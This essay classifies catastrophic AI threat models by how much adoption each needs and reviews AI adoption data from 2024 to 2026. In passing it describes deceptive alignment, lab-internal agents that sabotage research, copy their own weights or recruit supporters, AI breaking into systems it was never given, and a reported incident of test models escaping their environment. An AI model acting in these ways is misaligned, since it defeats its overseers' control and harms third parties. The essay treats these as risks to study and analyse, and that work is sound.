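# Catastrophic AI threat models sorted by how much adoption each requires

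## What do adoption and diffusion mean, and why are they disputed in AI risk?

In the study of AI risk, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about: who or what sets it off, which capabilities the AI needs, and what else has to be true of the world. Usually, somebody has to be using the AI, but how many people must be using it varies enormously between threat models.

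Some AI catastrophes could happen only if a system were widely adopted. Suppose a single company's AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions) controlled almost every phone and laptop in the world, then misbehaved and destroyed the data on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise this possibility in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The fault would be catastrophic because of the number of users. If the agent had only a thousand customers, a thousand people would lose their data.

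In the second case the AI has no customers. A company trains a model and uses it in its own data centre to design better models, until it has a system that its staff cannot control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that starts similarly, with AI speeding up AI research inside one company. A related but very small incident has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised part of another company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

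New technologies usually spread slowly. Slow adoption would give society years or decades of warning if every AI catastrophe required mass use, but it might give none if some could be caused by AI inside a single building.

### Catastrophes and the routes to them

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when the harm would be widespread and significant, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, are a subset. Chin breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. One can then ask how many people must be using the AI for each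 link to hold.

Chin prefers to avoid the phrase "threat modelling" because in cybersecurity it implies an attacker, and some AI harms have none. That is a fair point about the term's origin. But as Chin also notes, people often use it interchangeably with "risk modelling", and this looser sense has the advantage of including accidents.

There is no agreed list of routes to AI catastrophe. Chin cites more than a dozen ways of dividing them up, but the same few routes recur. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) names the two usual candidates for misuse, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same post treats the concentration of power in a few human hands as a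 separate category, and it does differ, because the people involved want to rule and not merely to destroy.

An accident is harm that nobody, human or AI, was pursuing. An agent that wipes every phone because of a bug has caused an accident, but wiping them to stop people from switching it off would be a step in a takeover. Gradual disempowerment is the slowest route, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power.

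### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor take their terms from older research on how innovations spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, diffusion can require changes to social norms, the law and how firms work.

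Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the sequence with one example. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is the innovation. Early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps. The last stage, which the slides call adaptation, is "extreme personalization", presumably meaning that people run software made for them alone. This last step is far bigger than the others and depends least on the model.

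Electricity shows how long that step can take. For nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners who bought the new machinery gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, but deployment only makes the model available, and people may not use it. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

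Use then rose sharply with GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use reasoning. The earlier low use supports the argument that availability does not by itself produce use. But the later rise shows that once people open an app every day, its maker can raise their use of a new capability by changing a default, without users having to learn anything. Whether they rely on the capability for anything important changes much more slowly.

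### The case that risk comes with use

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, as they summarize it in the September guide, is that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. A new capability affects society through a long chain of products, decisions, habits and rules, and people can intervene at any point in it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than most of the AI safety community supposes.

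"AI as Normal Technology" bases its case partly on how organisations behave when mistakes have serious consequences. It draws on an earlier list, compiled by its authors and colleagues, of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend. Most of these still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A sepsis prediction tool sold by Epic, a maker of hospital software, illustrates why organisations are cautious. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

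They apply the same reasoning to an AI with dangerous goals. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down. On this view, the path to adoption filters out such systems, because a system has to do well at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones.

The filter seems to work well against a clumsy system, but less well against one that behaves well while people are watching and changes once it has power, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch deception. They may be right, but that depends on how good detection becomes, and slow adoption only gives developers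 more time to improve it.

Kapoor and Narayanan limit their argument in two further ways. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. Slow diffusion was also never their main answer to misuse. In May 2026, they explained in *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed of diffusion supports their forecast about jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Readers who conclude from their work that "AI spreads slowly, so we are safe" have merged these two arguments.

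### The reply that a few adopters are enough

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by several of the people behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool. Meanwhile, its doctors ask ChatGPT whether their treatment plans miss anything, which requires no committee's approval.

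Their list of the adopters who matter is more important for catastrophic risk. It includes only AI companies, the government (above all politicians and their staff) and the military. The rest of the economy could lag for decades without much affecting their scenario. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models in their own work, so the usual obstacles to diffusion barely slow them. If AI then speeds up AI research enough, the company will have systems that can help it overcome the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

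Their most vivid example is from April 2025, when several news outlets suggested that the Trump administration had used a chatbot to work out its tariffs, because the published rates resembled a formula that popular models gave when asked. The administration denied it and nobody has proved it, so the episode is weak evidence of how governments use AI. But it does illustrate a problem with measuring adoption by hours of use. A staffer could have got those numbers in one session, and this measure would have recorded only a few minutes of use for a change in world trade.

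Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their guide. They argue that surveys showing widespread AI use in risky professions mostly pick up mundane uses, such as transcribing a doctor's notes. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion is a more serious use, but the doctor still makes the decision, and malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from going further. This seems convincing for doctors, but it is harder to identify an equivalent of malpractice law inside an AI company or a defence ministry. The AI Futures Project also has fairly thin evidence on the military. It cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, and admits it does not know the details of how the department uses AI. The contracts show that the department intends to use AI, which is much weaker evidence than showing that it relies on AI.

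Part of the dispute is over whether "deployment" includes a company's use of its own unreleased model for its own research. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor can keep their claim that risk arises at deployment, but the claim is much less reassuring, because deployment then requires only one eager firm rather than a long chain of adopters. If it doesn't, the claim is false as stated, at least for small harms, since the models in the OpenAI incident did their damage during a test.

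### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a statement of shared views with three of the *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exists. They define this as AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Before then, when AI automates one part of a job, including AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Industries hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems. A footnote from the *AI 2027* side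 adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, but they disagree about whether a laboratory could produce it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* puts this difference at the centre of the dispute. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because each round of improvement had to wait for data from real roads, and safety limited how fast the trials could grow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most powerful AI to develop like the cars. In that case, the technology cannot become catastrophically dangerous without first spreading, so the speed of diffusion limits the danger as well as the benefits. *AI 2027* predicts that AI research will be closer to chess.

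More surprisingly, all five agree that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic if they happened in secret. A secret model has not diffused, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be granting that development alone can matter. But their stated reason is only that secrecy would hinder the oversight and coordination that society may need whichever view is right. The group also opposes giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. In each case, a single adopter would be enough to create the danger.

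Both camps have since updated their views. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now plan to measure progress towards self-improvement directly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published the same day in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI systems good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. One camp therefore expects, within about a year, something close to the event that the other considers most likely to break its framework.

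General arguments about how fast technologies spread will not settle the dispute, because the two sides often have different harms in mind. Slow adoption would make it much harder for an agent to wipe every phone, but it might do nothing to prevent a company from losing control of a model it never sold. The arguments on each side therefore have to be assessed separately for each threat.

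## How can a threat be sorted by the adoption it needs?

Threats can be sorted by the least adoption each needs, meaning the smallest extent of AI use at which every causal step leading to the harm can happen. For each step, an analyst identifies who must already be using AI, how many of them there must be, and how much authority they must have given it. The most demanding step sets the requirement for the whole chain. If several chains lead to the same harm, the chain with the lowest requirement determines how the threat is sorted.

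*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a convenient template. It treats a threat model as one possible causal pathway with five stages: somebody develops a capability, it becomes available (the paper calls this "diffusion", though "deployment" would be closer), somebody uses it, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to mass-produce emails, each tailored to trick one person. Somebody at an arms manufacturer falls for one. The criminal then copies sensitive files about a weapon and sells them to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns how to defeat it. Only the criminal has to use AI, so this threat needs just one user, and the model needs permission only to write text.

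Chin's pathway for a gradual loss of control, by contrast, includes widespread adoption as one of its steps. Capable AI comes into widespread use and displaces people from their jobs, and people without wages cannot afford the basics. A few firms could not bring this about on their own, however much they trusted their systems.

An AI can also take access that nobody gave it. It could cause a blackout by breaking into the control room of a power company that had never adopted AI, whereas causing one through controls the company handed over requires adoption. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) allows for both routes in its "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems either have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control or could acquire them by themselves. Slow diffusion directly limits only the access that people grant.

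Authority is harder to measure than the number of users. Stix and colleagues look at where and why people deploy a system, what means it has of affecting the world, and what permissions it has to use them. An assistant with a million users who check every draft may have less authority than a single program that runs a regional power grid. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) counts both breadth of use and the autonomy people grant as adoption, and treats capability as a separate uncertainty. Two of its five scenarios have similarly slow progress in capability, but adoption is limited in one and significant in the other. Combining breadth and autonomy is convenient for planners but too coarse for sorting threats, because some threats need many users and others need only one who has stopped checking the system's work.

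### What a threat needs and what makes it worse

Wider adoption can make a threat more likely without being necessary for it. If ten times as many people use a model that can help with weapons, a would-be attacker is more likely to be among them. But the attack still needs only one attacker, so the minimum adoption required stays the same.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a similar separation. It sorts risks by cause and separately lists "risk amplifiers", such as competitive races and corporate indifference, which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Applied to adoption, the test is whether the threat could still lead to catastrophe without a given kind of adoption. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same test for the powers a government might need in an AI crisis. It counts a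 power as necessary only if the response would fail without it and nothing could realistically replace it. Replacements matter for adoption too. An AI that needed to move equipment could use robots, but it could also hire couriers, so widespread robots would help it but would not be necessary.

A threat is harder to sort when its harm grows in proportion to the number of users, as with the agent that wipes its customers' phones. Every step of that chain works with a single customer, but the result isn't a catastrophe. The chain therefore needs a final step for the size of the harm, and the adoption required then depends on what counts as catastrophic. Grey and Segerie use the word for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, so an agent that harmed only its own users would need about that many. Chin's definition also includes severe disruption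 of the global order, which a much smaller number of well-placed users might cause.

### Four levels of use

Threats are better sorted into broad levels of adoption than by exact numbers, because nobody can say precisely what share of firms a threat needs. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, provides most of the material for these levels. It argues that testing just before release makes sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but that a powerful AI can endanger the public before it has any buyers.

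At the lowest level, a model's weights exist, but the developer need not be using the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model, so a thief could be its only user. METR points out that the risk of theft is unusually hard to reverse. A company can end the risk from outside customers by closing public access, and the risk from its own staff by stopping internal use, but the weights could still be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

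The next category is lab-internal use, where only the developer runs the model. METR lists threats from employees who secretly misuse it, and from agents that sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters. Some of this could happen during training. Even if an AI has very few users, helping to build its successor gives it influence over a system that millions of people may later use.

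Niche use covers two situations. In the first, a handful of outside users, like the criminal with the phishing emails, need access to AI and little else. In the second, a single institution whose decisions have very large effects, such as a military command, must have handed over some real judgement to AI. Both belong to the same level because average adoption across society is almost no guide to either. A terrorist or a general could use AI in a country where hardly anyone else does.

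Wide use means that much of the economy or the state has given AI real work or real decisions. A billion people asking a chatbot for recipes would not meet this condition, though that might be a step towards it.

### When slower diffusion delays a threat

A threat becomes possible once the capability exists and adoption has reached the level the threat needs. If the capability arrives in year C and adoption reaches that level in year A, the threat becomes possible in year max(C, A), the later of the two. Slower diffusion pushes back A, but this delays the threat only if the new A is later than C.

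As an invented example, suppose that 0.1% of organisations use AI in year 0 and that adoption then grows logistically, almost exponentially at first and more slowly as it nears 100%. With a growth rate of r a year, adoption reaches a share p after ln(999 × p / (1 − p)) / r years. At a rate of 1, it reaches 1% after 2.3 years and 50% after 6.9. Halving the rate doubles both times, to 4.6 and 13.8 years. Suppose also that the dangerous capability arrives in year 5, regardless of adoption.

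| What the threat needs | Year adoption gets there, rate 1 | Year adoption gets there, rate 0.5 | Year the threat becomes possible, rate 1 | Year the threat becomes possible, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-internal use | no outside adoption needed | no outside adoption needed | 5 | 5 |
| 1% adoption | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% adoption | 6.9 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

Halving the speed of adoption delays the threat that needs half of all organisations by 6.9 years, but it does not delay the other two. The 1% threat is almost delayed. At the halved speed, adoption reaches 1% less than five months before the capability arrives, and any growth rate below about 0.46 would start to delay the threat.

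The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the capability arrives in year 5. If it arrived in year 1, slower adoption would delay the 1% threat too, from year 2.3 to year 4.6. If it arrived in year 10, the 50% threat would move only from year 10 to year 13.8, and if it arrived in year 15, slower adoption would not delay any of the threats. Whether slow diffusion helps therefore depends both on how much adoption a threat needs and on whether capability or adoption is the bottleneck, and the bottleneck can change as models improve.

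A single curve greatly simplifies real adoption. If a threat needs one particular military command to adopt AI, it becomes possible only when that command hands over its decisions, which could be long before or long after the average organisation does. Breadth and authority may also grow at different speeds, so a threat that needs both becomes possible only when the slower one reaches the required level.

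The rule also gives the date at which a harm becomes possible, which may be well before it happens, if it ever does. Stix and colleagues distinguish the state of vulnerability from the catalyst that turns it into a loss of control. The catalyst could be misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. They think society will probably reach a state of vulnerability unless it carefully manages the pressure to use AI in high-stakes settings, and that it would then have to prevent a catalyst indefinitely. If they are right, the value of a delay depends mainly on what people do with the extra years.

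### How earlier classifications treat adoption

The most familiar way to sort AI risks is by who or what is at fault, which usually means dividing them into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that this division covers only the last step of the causal chain. Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

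Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation that people act in. A count of users could easily miss such effects. If AI helped one state track another's nuclear submarines, the threatened state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed might involve no AI at all. This threat would need only one military to adopt the system, and perhaps not even that, because the fear that a rival has it could have a similar effect.

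But structural risks also include mass unemployment, which needs adoption across an economy. Misuse and accidents also vary widely in the adoption they need, from one criminal or one test car to systems that millions of people use. Knowing who would be at fault for a harm, if anyone, helps in deciding whom to regulate, but it helps very little in predicting whether slow diffusion would delay the harm.

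*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead sorts threats by how the catastrophe unfolds. In a decisive catastrophe, the effects of a single misaligned superintelligence spread everywhere and accelerate in one direction. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many AI systems that each disrupt part of society. These disruptions spread along narrower paths and reinforce one another until society is so fragile that one more shock causes a collapse.

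Accumulative risks seem to need wide adoption, but decisive risks may not always need little. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario takes place in 2040, when AI is part of almost every aspect of daily life and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. The attack itself might need only a few users, but the fragility that makes it catastrophic requires wide use, so the scenario as a whole does too.

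The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks doesn't settle how much adoption a decisive risk needs. Kasirzadeh assumes that the world's infrastructure is extensively connected to the superintelligence, so its effects can spread quickly. If people made those connections by adopting the system, even a sudden catastrophe needs wide use. If the system made them itself by breaking in, the catastrophe may need no use outside the laboratory.

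Other classifications sort risks by timing, which sounds closer to adoption. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Of these risks, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest span both periods or have no clear timing. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to the period after deployment may hide threats from development. They also admit that the split is too simple, since companies now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles. A bigger problem for judging adoption is that "after deployment" covers everything from the first customer to the billionth.

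The older *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) uses the same two periods differently, to classify systems by when they acquire their dangerous properties. A model could acquire bad aims in training but be unable to do much harm until half the economy relied on it.

Chin scores six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions: intent, competency (whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful), entity (human or AI), polarity (one agent or several), linearity, reach and order (direct or indirect effects). None of these dimensions measures adoption, including reach, which covers whether the harm falls on those involved or on third parties. Biological weapons and sudden loss of control get nearly the same scores, though they raise very different questions about who has to be using the AI.

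Chin's step-by-step pathways are much more useful here, because adoption is often one of the steps. They also help separate the speed of a harm from the speed of the adoption behind it. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion of American share value in less than half an hour. The switch to automated trading that made this possible had taken years.

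Mengesha and colleagues come closest to sorting threats by adoption. They vary their crisis scenarios by concentration, among other things, meaning whether few or many actors have deployed or can access the AI. They do this for loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks, but not for seizures of power. Concentration describes how widely the AI has been adopted in a given scenario, not the minimum adoption the harm requires. A cyberattack in a world where everyone has the model would count as diffuse, even if a single attacker could carry it out.

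### Where the method is weak

Labels such as "takeover" and "misuse" cover many different chains, which can need very different amounts of adoption. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted the government powers that each of their scenarios made indispensable. The count varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. This evidence is only suggestive, because they had rated just 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, and they were studying responses to a crisis rather than its causes. Still, it is a good reason to apply the test to particular chains and to distrust any single adoption level given for a whole family of threats.

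The test also depends on how fully someone has written out the steps to catastrophe. Chin notes that arguments for a sudden loss of control typically do not explain how the catastrophe would physically happen, and has to borrow the steps from a work of fiction. In the resulting pathway, a superintelligent AI is "developed and deployed" and then acts on the world, but sorting the threat by adoption would require knowing to whom the AI is deployed and with what powers.

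Capability can substitute for adoption, because the more an AI can do or take by itself, the less people have to hand it. If someone assumes a system that can break into anything and persuade anyone, almost every takeover needs adoption by just one laboratory, while a sceptic who assumes a weaker system will conclude that takeover needs adoption across half the economy. They may think they disagree about diffusion when they actually disagree about how capable the AI will be, so a threat model has to specify the AI's capability before anyone counts users.

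Slower adoption can delay a family of threats by less than the delay rule implies, because a stronger model may need less adoption to cause the same harm. Suppose, keeping the invented figures, that the harm could come from the year-5 model with 50% adoption or from a stronger model that arrives in year 8 and needs only 1%. With fast adoption, the weaker model makes the harm possible in year 6.9. With slow adoption, the weaker model couldn't cause the harm until year 13.8, but the stronger one makes it possible in year 8. Halving the speed of adoption therefore delays the harm by about one year instead of seven.

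The two dates may not be independent either, since customers' money can help pay for the next model and their data can help improve it. If slower adoption delayed the capability from year 5 to year 7, it would delay even the threat that needs no customers.

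## How fast is AI spreading, and among whom?

Whether a threat already has the adoption it requires depends on how far AI has spread, and different measures of that spread give very different results. In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Among those with jobs, 40.5% used it for work, but this use took up only 5.3% of all work hours, or about two hours of a 40-hour week for the average worker. All three figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes results from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of working-age adults.

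### Why the headline numbers differ

According to the notes to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, workers count as users if they answer yes to the survey question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Someone who drafts one email a month with AI therefore counts as much as a programmer who works with it all day. By this generous standard, the share of adults using AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

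Adoption is much lower by stricter measures. Gallup found that 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but only 15% used it daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites PNC Bank card data suggesting that about 2% of American households pay for an AI subscription. Free versions and employers' subscriptions presumably explain much of the gap between use and payment.

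It is also unclear how fast use is growing. The share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. But use at work seems to have fallen over the summer. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the tracker's May figures were 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of work hours, both higher than in August. A fall over one quarter could easily be noise or the effect of summer holidays.

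User counts are even less informative. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. AI as Normal Technology objects that a social network is of little use until other people join, and that Netflix started as a subscription service with a limited catalogue. ChatGPT was useful from the first day and had enormous publicity. A year later it had apparently grown to only 200 million users. Two months is also too short for people to have reorganised their work around it.

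Estimates for firms vary more than those for individuals. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's data. But Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but that figure seems to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not be typical.

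Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares surveys from late 2025 whose estimates of AI adoption ran from 18% to 78%. The estimates probably differ mainly because some surveys count firms while others count workers or give more weight to large employers. If 99 firms have one employee each and no AI, and one firm has 99 employees and uses AI, then only 1% of firms have adopted it, but half of all workers are at a firm that has. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers. These firms are also the most likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from the Census data that 40.7% of them used it by October 2026.

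The 78% figure includes everyone who works at an adopting firm, even people who never use AI, so Allen treats it as an upper limit on how many workers have access. It is close to useless for assessing threats that depend on how much work people have handed over to AI.

Changes in survey wording also make the trend hard to read. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. Some of the rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to 24.6% in October 2026 therefore comes from the rewording. On October 19, 2026, the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

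### Wide but shallow

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's article of the same title (2026). But fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them. People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use AI at all.

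Firms show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing. The effects so far are correspondingly small. Of the firms that answered the Bureau's question on jobs between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. The rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

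These averages hide some very heavy users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. It found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Workers estimated their own savings, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but the inequality is too large for rounding to explain.

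None of these surveys directly measures how much work people delegate to agents. The closest measure in Gallup's data is automation, which 16% of AI users, or about 8% of all workers, mention. That could include anything from an agent running a whole process to a script that sorts emails. In the Census working paper, 66% of adopting firms used AI only to help workers with their tasks, so at most about 6% of all firms had gone further by January 2026. Agents have improved a good deal since then.

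AI is spreading faster across firms than across work hours. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If it continued along a logistic curve, like the invented one used earlier for the delay rule, it would reach half around the end of 2028. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of work hours in which workers used AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. On the same kind of curve, that share would reach half in about 2036.

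That date depends heavily on where the calculation ends. If it ends in August 2026 instead, when the share was 5.3%, the share doesn't reach half of all work hours until the late 2040s. Hours may also become a worse measure as agents improve, because an agent that works unattended overnight could take over a great deal of work while adding almost nothing to the time people spend using AI.

### Electricity, the computer and the internet

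Edison's first central generating station opened in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1919. The large productivity gains followed in the 1920s, once owners had rebuilt their factories.

The personal computer spread faster. IBM launched its first PC in 1981. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. The internet became a mass-market product around 1995 and reached half of American adults about five years later.

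ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the second quarter of 2025 more than half of working-age Americans were using generative AI. At work, it reached about 44% of employees in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to the Harvard tracker. The comparison is partly unfair, because trying a chatbot is free and so shows less commitment than buying a computer did. An office that bought one in the 1980s spent well over a thousand dollars and probably meant to use it.

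AI differs from earlier technologies in several ways, including its low price and almost instant delivery. AI as Normal Technology describes how a family in the 1990s would hear about the internet, wait for computers to get cheaper, practise at work or at a friend's house, and then start with a slow and expensive connection. A new AI capability, by contrast, appears in an app that people already have. The newsletter concedes that instant delivery has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but argues that it mainly makes adoption feel faster, because people have to decide immediately whether to use each new feature.

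Office workers can open a chatbot in a browser without their employer's permission, so AI can also spread in a way that factory electrification in 1900 could not. The Census working paper found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. It concludes that adoption happens from the bottom up as well as from the top down.

Free access and instant delivery make it much easier to start using AI, but they do much less to shorten the later stage, in which organisations change who does what. That stage took decades with electricity, so the comparison with electricity is still somewhat useful for threats that require people to hand over real authority to AI.

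### The argument over speed

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion relies heavily on safety-critical work, and their best-known cautionary example is the hospital sepsis tool described earlier. They also argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back. Earlier software has already delivered much of the easy gain, and regulation or coordination often slows what remains. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious benefits of modernising it.

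Evidence from radiology supports them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. A decade later, radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026).

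Some of their other evidence is dated. Their figure for how few people used ChatGPT's reasoning models predates GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that AI took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours when 40% of adults used it. The 2026 figures are higher, but still low enough to support the basic point.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI can spread without institutions changing first, because it is general and human-like enough to fit into existing work. Lawyers, for example, can consult it as they would a paralegal. The project cites a 2024 study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to write code.

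These figures are out of date, and at least two of them look high even for their time. AI as Normal Technology cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion. The figure for doctors above is six times higher. It measures a slightly different behaviour, but much of the gap probably comes from which doctors the researchers asked. The 79% figure for lawyers also looks high, because Allen reports that 62% of workers in professional services, a sector that includes law firms, used generative AI in November 2025, a year or more later. Lawyers could be well ahead of accountants and engineers, but 79% at that earlier date would put them very far ahead.

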